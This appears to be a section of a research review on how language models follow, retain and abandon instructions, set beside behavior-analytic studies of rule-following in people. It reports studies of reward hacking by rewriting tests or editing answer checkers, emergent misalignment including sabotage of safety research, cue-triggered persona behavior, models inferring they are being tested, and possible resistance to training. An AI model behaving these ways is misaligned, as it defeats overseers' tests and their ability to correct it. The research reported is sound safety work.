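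### When later training contradicts the rule

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how strongly such reading affects a model's behavior. They invented a trading company whose dispatcher chooses one of five ships for each route, and a Charter of seven rules for choosing. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which following the Charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice of ship. When the two later led to different choices, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time.

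The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit ahead of the Charter. The model's rate of following the Charter fell to 13%. It could still describe the Charter's rules and endorsed them about as often as before.

In another version, the examples demonstrated only five of the seven rules. The model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy trained on unrelated documents. The gain shrank when the researchers removed examples of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions, so part of the gain came from those in-document examples rather than from the stated rules.

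People in the standard experiment keep following a rule even when outcomes contradict it, whereas this model abandoned one after training on only 164 contrary examples. The two results are hard to compare, because the examples gave the model answers to copy rather than consequences of its own choices. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came closer to testing a rule against consequences. They trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on a constitution of five rules and then rewarded it for breaking some of them. It learned to break them. In one of the two settings it learned more slowly than a model without the constitution, and its reasoning text usually included an argument that the rule didn't cover the case. Putting the constitution back into the context did not restore the earlier behavior.

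*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable made models describe it favorably, but the models still became broadly misaligned once rewards had taught them to hack. The paper concludes that documents can install new associations more predictably than they can override old ones.

By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Their rewards targeted harmlessness and so supported what the documents had taught. These results fit together if a rule read in training lasts unless later rewards oppose it.

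### Recalling a rule, knowing its source and setting it aside

A person who has read a rule can often recite it, remember where it came from and decide to ignore it. Researchers have tested some of these abilities in models much more than others.

Recall is well tested. Even the smallest models in the chatbot experiment learned to recall the descriptions, though they were much worse at acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution also did better on the blackmail test. The Charter experiment shows that a model can recall a rule without following it, just as a driver can know the speed limit and exceed it.

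There is only partial evidence that models can trace a rule to the text where they read it. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news outlets. For 40 of the chatbots, further training text confirmed one of the two descriptions, which came from the same outlet three times out of four. When asked about the other 20, the model gave answers that matched the more reliable outlet 92% of the time. The source therefore affected which description the model recalled, but the researchers did not ask it to name the source. Khursheed and colleagues asked models why they had made certain choices. One model, trained to treat its rules as binding because a constitution assigned them, cited the constitution. Since training had taught it that reason along with the rules, its answer doesn't show that it could trace a rule to something it had read.

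None of these experiments directly tests whether a model can set such a rule aside when asked. They changed behavior through more training, whereas a person can drop a rule as soon as someone announces that it no longer applies. One could test this directly by stating in the prompt that the company had repealed the Charter and recording which ship the model chose. If the model kept following the Charter, the rule would have left the kind of bias that behavior analysts expect in people.

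Such a bias is more plausible here than for a rule in a prompt, because an experimenter can't delete a sentence from the weights. A developer can restore an earlier version of the weights, but that also undoes everything the model has learned since. A rule read in training is therefore more like a rule a person has heard. Models still allow a better comparison than people do, since researchers can train a second copy without the rule.

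### Imitation as a rival explanation

Human text contains many examples of people following rules, including people who follow them for too long. A model trained to predict that text could learn to reproduce this pattern. It might keep playing Sam at rock–paper–scissors because people who have heard that Sam is weak tend to do so, even though the model lacks the causes that act on people, such as a wish for approval.

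One way to test this is to change people's behavior through a cause that can't operate in a model. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used time pressure. In five experiments covering 13 models, they asked whether someone had broken a rule. Suppose an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a barefoot guest with filthy feet does the reverse. In an earlier experiment, people who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to the purpose, and people who had to wait 15 seconds gave more weight to the wording.

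The researchers gave models the same cases with a reminder such as "you will only have 4 seconds to answer." The reminder didn't change how long a model could compute, because in either condition a valid answer was a single token. The table compares the condition with a delay to the condition with time pressure:

| Who answered | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|
| People, with a real delay | More weight on wording, less on purpose |
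| GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B | No detectable effect |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | More violations found when only the wording was broken |
| Claude 3 Opus | More violations found when only the wording or only the purpose was broken |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | More weight on wording, less on purpose |
| GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 | More weight on purpose |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the human pattern even though they had just as much time to think. They may have learned it from the published experiment or from other writing about hurried people. Some prompts also encouraged imitation by telling the model that it was a participant in a study. These effects often disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompt or renumbered the answers, but the influence of wording and purpose persisted through every such change.

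A further experiment varied how much reasoning five newer models did before answering. Three showed no detectable change. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B moved toward the purpose of the rule, whereas a delay moves people away from it. By contrast, merely mentioning a delay made some models more like people, though that experiment used different models.

Nunes and colleagues argue that the models have a general grasp of rules and are not simply reciting published results. Their best evidence is a set of new cases, which they wrote after four of the models had finished training. A rule's wording and purpose still shaped those models' answers. Both the models and the 115 human participants gave slightly less weight to wording in the new cases, which the researchers hadn't expected. These results count strongly against memorization but less against imitation, because a model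 that had learned how people judge rules in general would also handle new cases as people do. The experiments concern judgments about whether other people broke a rule, and a model might judge such cases as a person would without following its own instructions as a person would.

### A model trained to imitate participants

Centaur is a model built to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-weight model from Meta, on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. The training only made the model assign higher probability to the participants' actual choices, and did not reward it for following instructions or earning points.

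In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on a game with two options. One option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than ordinary Llama did. But when Centaur played the game itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Ordinary Llama adapted more clearly.

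Prediction and play can differ this much because most choices repeat the one before. If a learner chooses one option 50 times and then the other 50 times, a program that always predicts a repeat is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But when the same program makes its own choices, it never switches. A model can therefore keep making the old choice after a reversal because it has learned to continue a record of choices, without following any rule. This may also help explain why smaller models copy their own failed attempts.

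Other researchers have asked whether Centaur uses its instructions at all. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, describe earlier work in which Liu and Ding removed the instructions in four experiments, or replaced them with adversarial ones. Removing them cost little accuracy. Oh and Gobet then trained smaller models on the same data as Centaur and removed parts of the prompt in 27 experiments. They measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained:

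retention = (loss from guessing − loss with the altered prompt) ÷ (loss from guessing − loss with the full prompt)

Loss is the same penalty that pretraining uses. A retention of 1 means the model's predictions got no worse, and 0 means it did no better than guessing. Without the instructions, retention averaged 0.84. It fell to −0.12 when the researchers also hid what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, and to −0.26 when little remained except the earlier choices. The models therefore used the details of the task, although some of the drop below zero may be because the altered prompts were unfamiliar.

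Instructions may have affected the participants even if removing them worsens the model's performance only slightly. Someone who has heard that Sam is the weaker player will keep choosing Sam, and a model can continue that pattern from the record of choices, reproducing rule-governed behavior without having the rule in its context.

Imitation probably doesn't explain everything about how chat models treat outdated instructions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 presumably trained on much of the same human writing, yet one kept following the rule about Sam and the other adapted. That difference more likely comes from what happened after pretraining, when developers reward models for how they respond to instructions.

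## Instructions that are present while a model is being rewarded

In the standard experiment, a person hears a rule and then earns or misses points while following it. A language model is in a similar position only during reinforcement learning, when an instruction is in the context and rewards change the weights. A deployed model receives instructions but no reinforcement.

### What a reward strengthens

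Suppose a prompt tells a model to solve a programming problem without changing the tests. The model writes eight answers, and two of them rewrite the tests so that anything passes. If the scoring program checks only whether the tests pass, those two answers may get the top score. Training then adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely for the same prompt, even though it forbids them. Following the instruction affects the update only if the score reflects it.

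The instruction still influences which answers the model tries, and it is part of the context in which the rewarded answers become more likely. Because the model uses the same weights in every context, the change may also appear in other contexts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount an example in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. OpenAI had rewarded creature metaphors under a prompt for a "nerdy" persona, and a chatbot then mentioned goblins in conversations where they didn't belong.

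### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Inoculation prompting is a way to keep an unwanted behavior from spreading beyond training. Developers add a request for the behavior to the training prompts, then leave the request out when people use the model. Two groups introduced the method in 2025, and both trained models to copy example answers instead of using rewards.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training prompts, the model learned to use both Spanish and capitals, and did so in other conversations too. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English if that sentence was absent, but still often used capitals. In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French.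 After ordinary training, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the sentence was added only to the Spanish half, the trained model reliably answered in French.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security holes may start giving dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for three datasets that cause this. The models still learned the narrow behavior but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

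Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four kinds of flawed examples. They also measured how strongly each request produced the unwanted behavior before training, and correlated this with how well it worked as an inoculation:

| Flawed training examples | Request added during training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the test shown | Write code that works only on that test | 0.57 |
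| Praise for users, who are always right | Behave as if the user's answer is correct | 0.57 |
| Higher scores for restaurant reviews that mention ambiance | Score those reviews higher | 0.90 |
| Persuasive but abusive replies on Reddit | Write a mean reply | 0.69 |

Most of the requests reduced the unwanted habit without much loss of the skill the examples taught. But the request about the user's answer was much less effective when it began with "Respond as if" instead of "Behave as if". In preliminary tests, longer training also seemed to weaken the protection in two of the four settings.

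### The same idea with rewards

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so developers can use one prompt to produce an answer and another to update the weights. Wichers and colleagues outline such a procedure. The model answers an ordinary prompt, and the weights then move in proportion to

(score − average score) × ∇ log p(answer | prompt with the request added)

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of change, which they called recontextualization. According to Tan and colleagues, the tests showed that it can reduce reward hacking, also called specification gaming. In a separate case study, Azarbal and colleagues found that removing explanatory context increased reward hacking.

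MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tried inoculation on Anthropic's own programming tasks. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, models that learned to hack these tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the system prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack but did not become broadly misaligned. Hacking earned the reward in both cases, but what else the models learned from it depended on the prompt.

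Attempts to repeat this with open models have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which rewarded cheating over a correct solution. They ran the training four or five times for each condition. Without inoculation, models that learned to hack became more misaligned in simulated situations, such as ones where they could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Inoculated models also learned to hack, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to. Documents that presented hacking as acceptable had given no such protection.

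Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model under each of six prompts. It learned to hack under all of them, and soonest when the prompt asked it to. On two tests, misalignment was highest with the inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the method, because there was only one run per prompt and hacking caused little misalignment in these models to begin with.

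In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained with an instruction to hack still hack without it. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but could also earn the reward by editing the program that checked the answer. After training, they hacked nearly 100% of the time when the instruction was present and almost never when it was absent. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that inoculation limited hacking only partially and inconsistently. A penalty for changing the model's default behavior worked better, cutting hacking from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested.

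### Why a request might protect the model

Tan and colleagues propose that the request for Spanish makes the training answers less surprising to the model. If the prompt already asks for Spanish, the model can predict a Spanish answer without becoming more inclined to use Spanish in general.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and currently gives the unwanted one with probability p. Training it to copy that answer strengthens its preference for the answer in proportion to 1 − p. If the model must instead generate its own answers, and only the unwanted one earns a reward, the average effect is proportional to p(1 − p), because the model gives the rewarded answer only with probability p.

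| Chance of the unwanted answer before an update | Push from an example | Average push from reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A request that raises the chance of a behavior from 1% to 50% roughly halves the push in training on examples, but makes it 25 times as large in training on rewards. The latter fits Golechha and colleagues' finding that models hacked soonest when asked to. A request can speed up hacking and still reduce the total change in the weights, because moving from 50% to 99% is a change of 4.6 in log-odds, compared with 9.2 for moving from 1% to 99%. As Jose and Stastny point out, once nearly every answer is a hack, the scores stop differing and the weights almost stop changing.

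Tan and colleagues tested their explanation by giving neutral sentences new meanings. They first trained a small model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalized Spanish. Putting "You are Bob" in the fine-tuning prompts limited the spread of Spanish about as well as explicitly asking for Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. In another test, a request that described the insecure code prevented broader misalignment, but a similarly worded sentence that didn't mention the security flaw did not.

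The requests that Wichers and colleagues gave to Qwen 2, a model without instruction tuning, reduced the cheating it learned, although none of them had made it cheat before training. By the surprise account, such requests should have little effect. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid a certain programming language, worked much less well, so the meaning of the request somehow mattered. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports the more practical problem that inoculation prompts often failed to produce the unwanted behavior, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers generated ten rewordings and settled on "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

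### When the request becomes a trigger

Inoculation may also leave the unwanted behavior in the weights but attach it to the training prompt. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the method as moving the triggers for harmful behavior outside the prompts a model normally receives. The training prompt would then work like the light in Skinner's example of the rat and the lever.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for such triggers. They trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. When later questions used the same unusual format as those answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten more models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these models claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time without the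 instruction, but close to 100% of the time with it. Some also made the claim often when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

The meaning of a request affects how well it protects during training, but its wording can later act as a cue regardless of its meaning. A person who follows a rule should act differently when the rule is reversed. In this case, some of the models responded as if to a familiar signal, which resembles behavior shaped by experience more than behavior governed by a rule.

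Reinforcement learning trains models on their own answers, which may make the problem less severe. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, using either its own answers or another model's. Both sets of training examples included an instruction to be wrong. When the same instruction appeared later, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on the other model's. After training on its own answers, neither a harmless instruction with similar wording nor one with the opposite meaning triggered any misaligned answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

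How far a behavior spreads also depends on the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models, covering four behaviors, 15 prompts and two base models. Before training, they measured how much each prompt changed the base model's internal activity relative to no system prompt. The larger the change, the more the learned behavior was confined to its training prompt (correlations of 0.72 and 0.59). To test whether this relationship was causal, they first trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. When the model then learned to reward hack under the playful prompt, it did so about as often under other prompts. Without the first step, reward hacking was 18.5 percentage points more common under the playful prompt than under others.

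### A comparison with biased learning in people

In the distorted-learning account of how people follow advice, people learn more than usual from outcomes that agree with the advice. Inoculation seems to have the opposite effect. When a prompt asks for hacking and hacking earns the reward, the outcome agrees with the instruction, but the model may learn less that carries over to other contexts.

This looks more like Russin and colleagues' account of fast and slow learning, in which people and networks change less when they can already predict what will happen. The comparison is inexact because researchers test the model after removing the instruction but usually test people who still believe it. A closer test would withdraw the advice and then compare people who had received it with people who had seen the same outcomes without it. The advised group should still prefer the recommended option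 more than the other group does if advice magnifies outcomes that agree with it, and less if advice makes those outcomes less surprising.

Models can also generate their own instructions during training. OpenAI reports that late in reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, a model sometimes wrote elaborate reasoning about whether it was in a test and what the test rewarded. It could correctly identify a test of its alignment but wrongly infer that the test rewarded following every instruction, when the right response was to refuse a dangerous one. This resembles an uninstructed participant making up a rule about how to earn points. Because the reasoning comes before the answer, a reward can strengthen both the made-up rule and the behavior. A model trained without a stated rule may therefore still be following one it made up.

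Jose and Stastny are also concerned that more capable models may resist attempts to change them. If a model chose its answers in training partly to limit how much training changed it, its rewarded behavior would be a poor guide to how it would behave later.

### Whether a trained rule resists later rewards

The human experiments suggest that a model rewarded for following a rule should be slow to give it up when the rewards change. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded a model for breaking its constitution and saw this slowness in only one of two settings. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) proposes a more systematic experiment.

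The researchers would give an open model tasks in which finishing the job sometimes conflicts with a rule of conduct. In one phase, human judgments would determine which choice earns a reward, and in another, only finishing the job would earn one. The researchers would run the phases in both orders and vary their length. They would also compare training on the latest examples alone with training that replays the model's whole history.

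Brennan and colleagues have already run a version on very small neural networks. Each network trained on about 139 examples of every situation under human judgments, before a phase that rewarded only finishing the job. The table shows how often the networks then broke the rule in situations where the human judgments had never rewarded doing so:

| What the network learned to do | Training on new examples only | Replaying the whole history |
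|---|---|---|
| Predict which choice earns the reward | Over 97% after 3.5 new examples per situation | 12% after 21 |
| Repeat its own rewarded choices | 100% after 10 | Still never after 21 |

Under both methods, networks that kept training on their old examples (replay) largely kept the rule, while those that trained only on new examples soon stopped following it. The networks chose between two actions and processed no language, so we can't tell from these results whether a language model would do the same.

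A model could also start breaking a rule long before it breaks that rule most of the time. Brennan and colleagues calculate that an idealized learner that only counts past rewards, after n examples of good conduct, needs about n contrary examples to reverse its usual choice. But it has a 50% chance of having broken the rule at least once after only about √(2n ln 2) contrary examples, or 14 when n = 139.

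The proposed experiment would show how long trained conduct lasts, but not whether stating the rule makes it last longer. Testing that would require two copies of a model that are rewarded in the same way for good conduct, with the rule in only one copy's prompt. Both should follow the rule equally often before the rewards change to favor breaking it. If the instructed copy broke the rule once in 1,000 answers and the other copy broke it 50 times, the instructed copy would at first be rewarded for breaking it far less often, so it would change more slowly even if both copies learned equally well from each reward.

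## What makes an instruction hold and what loosens it

How quickly new rewards lead a learner to abandon a rule depends partly on how firmly the learner followed it at first. Behavior analysts attribute this firmness in people to a long history in which following instructions led to good results. Models follow instructions without such a history, and different factors make them stop.

### A history of rules that paid

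Podlesnik and Chase (2006), in *Sensitivity and Strength*, suggest why a few words from an experimenter can outweigh many rewards. Most people have been rewarded in many different ways for following many kinds of rules, so a new instruction draws on a much stronger habit than the one an experiment has just taught. They compare reward to mass in physics, because the more a behavior has been rewarded, the less a given disruption reduces it.

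In one experiment, six students answered simple addition problems for points. Three settled into their own pace, and the experimenters told each of the others to work at the pace of one of those three. Both groups earned points on the same schedule. When the experimenters played a television comedy next to the screen, the instructed students mostly kept closer to their usual pace than the others did. However, the instruction stayed on the screen throughout, so it may have helped simply as a reminder.

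People also follow rules that cost them money. *Why people follow rules* (2025) reports four experiments with 14,034 participants, in which people moved a circle across a screen while their starting sum of 20 units fell by one every second. The instructions explained that the fastest route earned the most, but added that "the rule is to wait" at a red light. People tended to wait. Since the task penalized waiting, their reasons must have come from outside it. They may have been rewarded for obedience in the past, or they may believe that people ought to follow rules.

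If people learn to follow rules from the consequences, they should follow a rule that has been rewarded often over one that has been rewarded rarely. Ruiz Méndez (2024), in *Toward a Procedure to Study Rule-Governed Choice*, tested this with eight students, two treasure chests and a colored circle. One rule might be "When the circle is red, press the left chest", and the other would be to press the right chest when the circle was blue. Following one rule was rewarded about every 10 seconds, and following the other about once a minute. After 18 one-minute rounds under each rule, the circle flickered between red and blue, so that both rules applied at once, and neither chest gave rewards.

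Six of the eight students favored the chest that went with the more rewarding rule. The median student gave it 71% of their presses, and the two exceptions divided theirs almost evenly. The sample is small. A bigger problem is that, as Ruiz Méndez concedes, the rewards alone may explain the preference, in which case these students weren't choosing between rules. In a second experiment, another eight students played without any rules, and seven of them favored the more rewarding side, with a median of 90%.

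He also suggests that choices between rules may obey the matching law, which says that an option's share of behavior equals its share of the rewards:

presses on A ÷ all presses = rewards from A ÷ all rewards

The law predicts that a rule earning six rewards a minute would get 6/7 of the presses, or 86%, against a rule earning one. That falls between the two medians, but it is only a rough check because the law describes choices between options that are still producing rewards.

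### Following instructions without practice

If models needed a similar history, a model that nobody had rewarded for complying wouldn't comply. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) went further by deleting the requests from a dataset of requests and replies. They then fine-tuned two pretrained models, each with 7 billion weights, on the replies alone. Such training can teach a model what replies look like, but not which reply belongs to which request.

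The models followed new instructions anyway. When another language model compared their answers with those of ordinary instruction-tuned models, they won more than 40% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. Models with no fine-tuning won less than 10% of the time. Pretrained models already rated a reply that fit the instruction above a reply to some other instruction, but they rated other continuations higher still, so they rarely produced the fitting reply.

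Training on a single narrow task often had a similar effect. A model fine-tuned only on grade-school math problems still gave a fairly normal recipe when asked for tiramisu. Models fine-tuned on poems, recipes or short computer programs also roughly followed general instructions, though models fine-tuned on chess games did not.

Hewitt and colleagues then tried adjusting a pretrained model's output without any fine-tuning. They wrote a short program that gives every possible next word a probability, and multiplied the two sets of probabilities:

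p(word) ∝ p(word, pretrained model) × p(word, program)

The program gradually makes the reply more likely to end, discourages a few words and formatting marks, and subtracts 1.5 from the score of any word already used, which cuts that word's relative probability to about 22% of what it was. None of these changes refers to the instruction. The model combined with this program still beat an instruction-tuned version of the same model about 24% of the time.

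A model therefore does not need a history of reinforced compliance to follow instructions. The ability must come largely from pretraining, probably from the many requests, questions and titles in human writing that come just before a fitting response. But these tests show only that a model will start to follow an instruction. Rewards could still affect how long it keeps following one when something else in the context conflicts with it.

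### Whether prediction counts as reinforcement

One reply is that these models did have a history of reinforcement, because pretraining is a form of it. Skinner proposed in *Verbal Behavior* that people learn language through reinforcement, and many later saw the linguist Noam Chomsky's critique of the book as the start of behaviorism's decline. *Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner's Approach to Language?* (2025) argues that the conversational skill of language models reopens the debate. According to its abstract, the models show that language can be learned from experience and that "reinforcement plays a crucial role in this process."

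Christiansen (2025) agrees that models learn language from experience, but he contrasts their experience with children's. He argues that models' linguistic abilities suggest statistical learning from text can be enough to learn language, whereas children learn by interacting with people who give them continuous feedback and social cues. Models get more human-like feedback only later in training, when developers use people's preferences as rewards. In *Reasoning Machines and Mediational Theory*, the behavior analysts Schlinger, Blakely and Xiang make a similar distinction. They describe older models as predicting words from statistical probabilities, and they compare models with people solving problems only when discussing a later kind of training, in which a correct answer makes the reasoning steps that led to it more likely.

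The same essay could also support the other side. Schlinger and colleagues hold that when a child hears "record album" and silently repeats it, the match between the two automatically reinforces the repetition, with no need for praise. One could argue that pretraining works the same way, since it also brings a learner's output closer to what other people have said.

But the child says something first, and the match results from saying it. In pretraining, the model doesn't pick a token. As *Next token prediction is a misleading term* explains, picking tokens is part of a different process, which generates text after training.

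Pretraining is closer to showing a model the answer than to reinforcement, because only a rewarded model learns from the consequences of what it did. Copying examples and earning rewards differ in the same way in inoculation prompting. If a model had to guess each token and was rewarded only for a match, its weights would still move in the same direction as in pretraining. But if it gave the correct token a probability of one in a thousand, it would need about a thousand guesses to get its first reward, while pretraining would start teaching it the token at once.

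Even under the broader definition, the behavior that pretraining reinforces is predicting text, including text in which people refuse requests, misunderstand them or change the subject. Pretraining therefore doesn't give a model a history in which following rules was reinforced more than not following them.

### When an instruction starts to cost something

The best-known account of how people stop following a bad instruction is Mark Galizio's 1979 paper *Contingency Shaped and Rule Governed Behavior*. Participants had to respond to avoid losing money, and instructions told them how often to do it. They kept following an inaccurate instruction until doing so lost them money.

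This helps to explain why students in the button-pressing experiment by Hayes and colleagues could carry on after the payoffs ended, since they lost no rewards by doing so. On Galizio's account, people stop following a rule that has become false only if they encounter the difference between the rule and what actually happens.

However, Shimoff and Matthews report in *Instructional Influence on Human Performance* that behavior may remain insensitive to new consequences even when people encounter them. Podlesnik and Chase describe a 1981 experiment by Shimoff and others, who first required people to pause between presses and then dropped the requirement. Instructions made adjustment less common but didn't always prevent it, as behavior adjusted in 8 of 20 instructed cases and 10 of 13 uninstructed ones.

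People may also neglect an accurate description if it does little to help them. Viúdez, Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Instructional control in choice tasks*, noticed a conflict between two lines of research. Behavior analysts kept finding that instructions influence choices, but some researchers who study gambles had found that people who had printed odds as well as experience chose like people with experience alone. The options in those gambles were worth about the same on average, so the odds gave people little reason to prefer either one.

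To test this explanation, Viúdez and colleagues gave 47 students a choice between a button that paid 40% of the time and one that paid either 20% or 80%. Students who could see the odds chose the better button more often. In a second experiment, with only ten students and options of equal average value, the researchers found no sign that descriptions affected choices. They concluded that descriptions matter when they make the better option easier to find. If so, the sentence about Sam in rock–paper–scissors should influence people strongly at first, because the two opponents differ so much.

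### When other text competes with the instruction

An instruction can lose its hold on a model even when following it has no downside. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told models to give a particular kind of answer to every question, such as "USA". They then filled the conversation with between 1 and 50 replies, presented as the model's own, that broke the instruction, for example by answering "EU". Finally, they asked a new question, with no reward or penalty for any answer, and recorded whether the model followed the instruction or the pattern.

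Five of the main tests called for one fixed word or sentence. The other eight called for varied replies, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier replies were in French. The table gives the share of answers that followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths of conversation, for seven of the 13 models:

| Model | Fixed replies | Varied replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
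| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

After three fixed replies that went against the instruction, only six of the 13 models still followed it more than half the time. General ability didn't explain the differences, since scores on a difficult science test and on a test of instruction following had no significant correlation with how well models resisted a fixed pattern. Developers have since released stronger models, so the individual figures are probably out of date.

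Varied replies might have helped because the model had to process each question or because there was no single phrase to copy. Camassa and Shiller tested these explanations separately on three models. When GPT-5.2 had to label each question as science or humanities, which requires processing the question but produces a one-word reply, it followed the instruction 17% of the time. When it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals or geography, it followed the instruction 79% or 94% of the time, depending on the topic. Gemma-3 27B showed a similar but smaller difference. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied replies help models keep following an instruction. Llama 3.3 is an exception, since it followed the instruction 93% of the time when labeling and only 51% or 73% when writing sentences.

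Compliance also depended on what the instruction asked for. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to express helpfulness or state a fact about the earth's shape 87% of the time, but followed the opposite instructions only 6% of the time. Agreement with a model's training therefore helps an instruction hold, independently of its wording or its place in the conversation.

### Why a pattern might win

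A model that copies the pattern may simply be continuing the text, or it may be drawing a reasonable conclusion about what the user wants. In one test, Hermes-4 received an instruction to translate into Russian, followed by 43 French translations that the user had not objected to. In its reasoning text, the model concluded that the user had probably meant French. A new employee who saw 43 approved invoices in a format the manual forbids might also decide that the manual was wrong.

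Telling the models that someone else had written the earlier replies should weaken that conclusion. When Camassa and Shiller gave six models this warning, five followed the instruction more often. Gemma-3 12B improved from 14% to 54%, but Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. The researchers attribute the fall to noise in a small sample, though a fall that large would be unusual by chance even with 15 trials. The warning also repeated the instruction, so some of the improvement may have come from the reminder.

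Reasoning before the answer helped both models tested. With fixed replies, GPT-5.2 rose to 64% from 10% or 17% (the paper gives both figures), and Hermes-4 rose from 2% to 68%. With varied replies, GPT-5.2 reached 92%. Hermes-4's reasoning sometimes concluded that it should follow the instruction, but the model then gave the other answer. In the rock–paper–scissors experiment, by contrast, extended reasoning did little to reduce the effect of an outdated rule. Both results make sense if reasoning mainly helps a model return to its instructions, which is useful only when those instructions are still right.

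OLMo 3.1 gives some evidence on where resistance comes from, because its developers publish versions from each stage of training. After training on example replies, the model followed the instruction 4% of the time with both fixed and varied replies. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies raised this to 11% with fixed replies and 22% with varied ones. A final stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards based on automatic checks, brought no further improvement. This result does not support the idea that rewarding a model's own compliance is what makes instructions hold, though it comes from one model and the rewards may have had little to do with conflicts of this kind.

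### Distance and rank

Instructions might also lose their effect in a long conversation just because so much text follows them. In the competing-pattern experiment, each added turn both moved the instruction further back and supplied another contrary reply, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance. But distance can't explain why many models stopped following the instruction within three short turns. It also had little effect on Llama 3.3, which still followed fixed-reply instructions 95% of the time after 50 turns.

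To measure fading separately, an experimenter could compare turns in which the replies obey the instruction with the same number of turns to which the instruction doesn't apply. If models copy their earlier replies, a long record of obedience should help them keep following the instruction. A lapse would then make later lapses more likely, because it would remain in the context as a contrary example.

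Position also matters because developers commonly put standing instructions in a system prompt, a message that comes before the user's, and train models to give it priority when the two conflict. Camassa and Shiller suggest that this training may explain Llama's unusual resistance. But their tests put the instruction in the user's first message and used the system prompt only to tell the model that it was a helpful assistant. Their explanation therefore requires that training on system prompts also made the model more faithful to users' instructions.

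People also rank the sources of their instructions, but the ranking can change with experience. Ruiz Méndez proposes that people who control the most effective consequences may have the most influence over which rules others follow. A new employee may learn within a week that the deputy's instructions matter more than the director's. A deployed model's tendency to prioritize the system prompt comes from training, and a user can't retrain it by rewarding disobedience. One could test how firm that ranking is by putting conflicting instructions in the system prompt and the user's message, then seeing whether the model's behavior changes when the conversation already includes replies that follow the user's instruction.

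### Predicting who will comply

We can better predict whether a person will keep following an instruction if we know how following rules has turned out for them in the past and what they give up by following this one now. For a deployed model, the better predictors are how developers trained it, how the instruction is worded, where it appears in the context and what the surrounding text shows the model doing. Consequences matter for a model mainly through training, since reported rewards have had only weak effects on the smaller models that researchers have tested.

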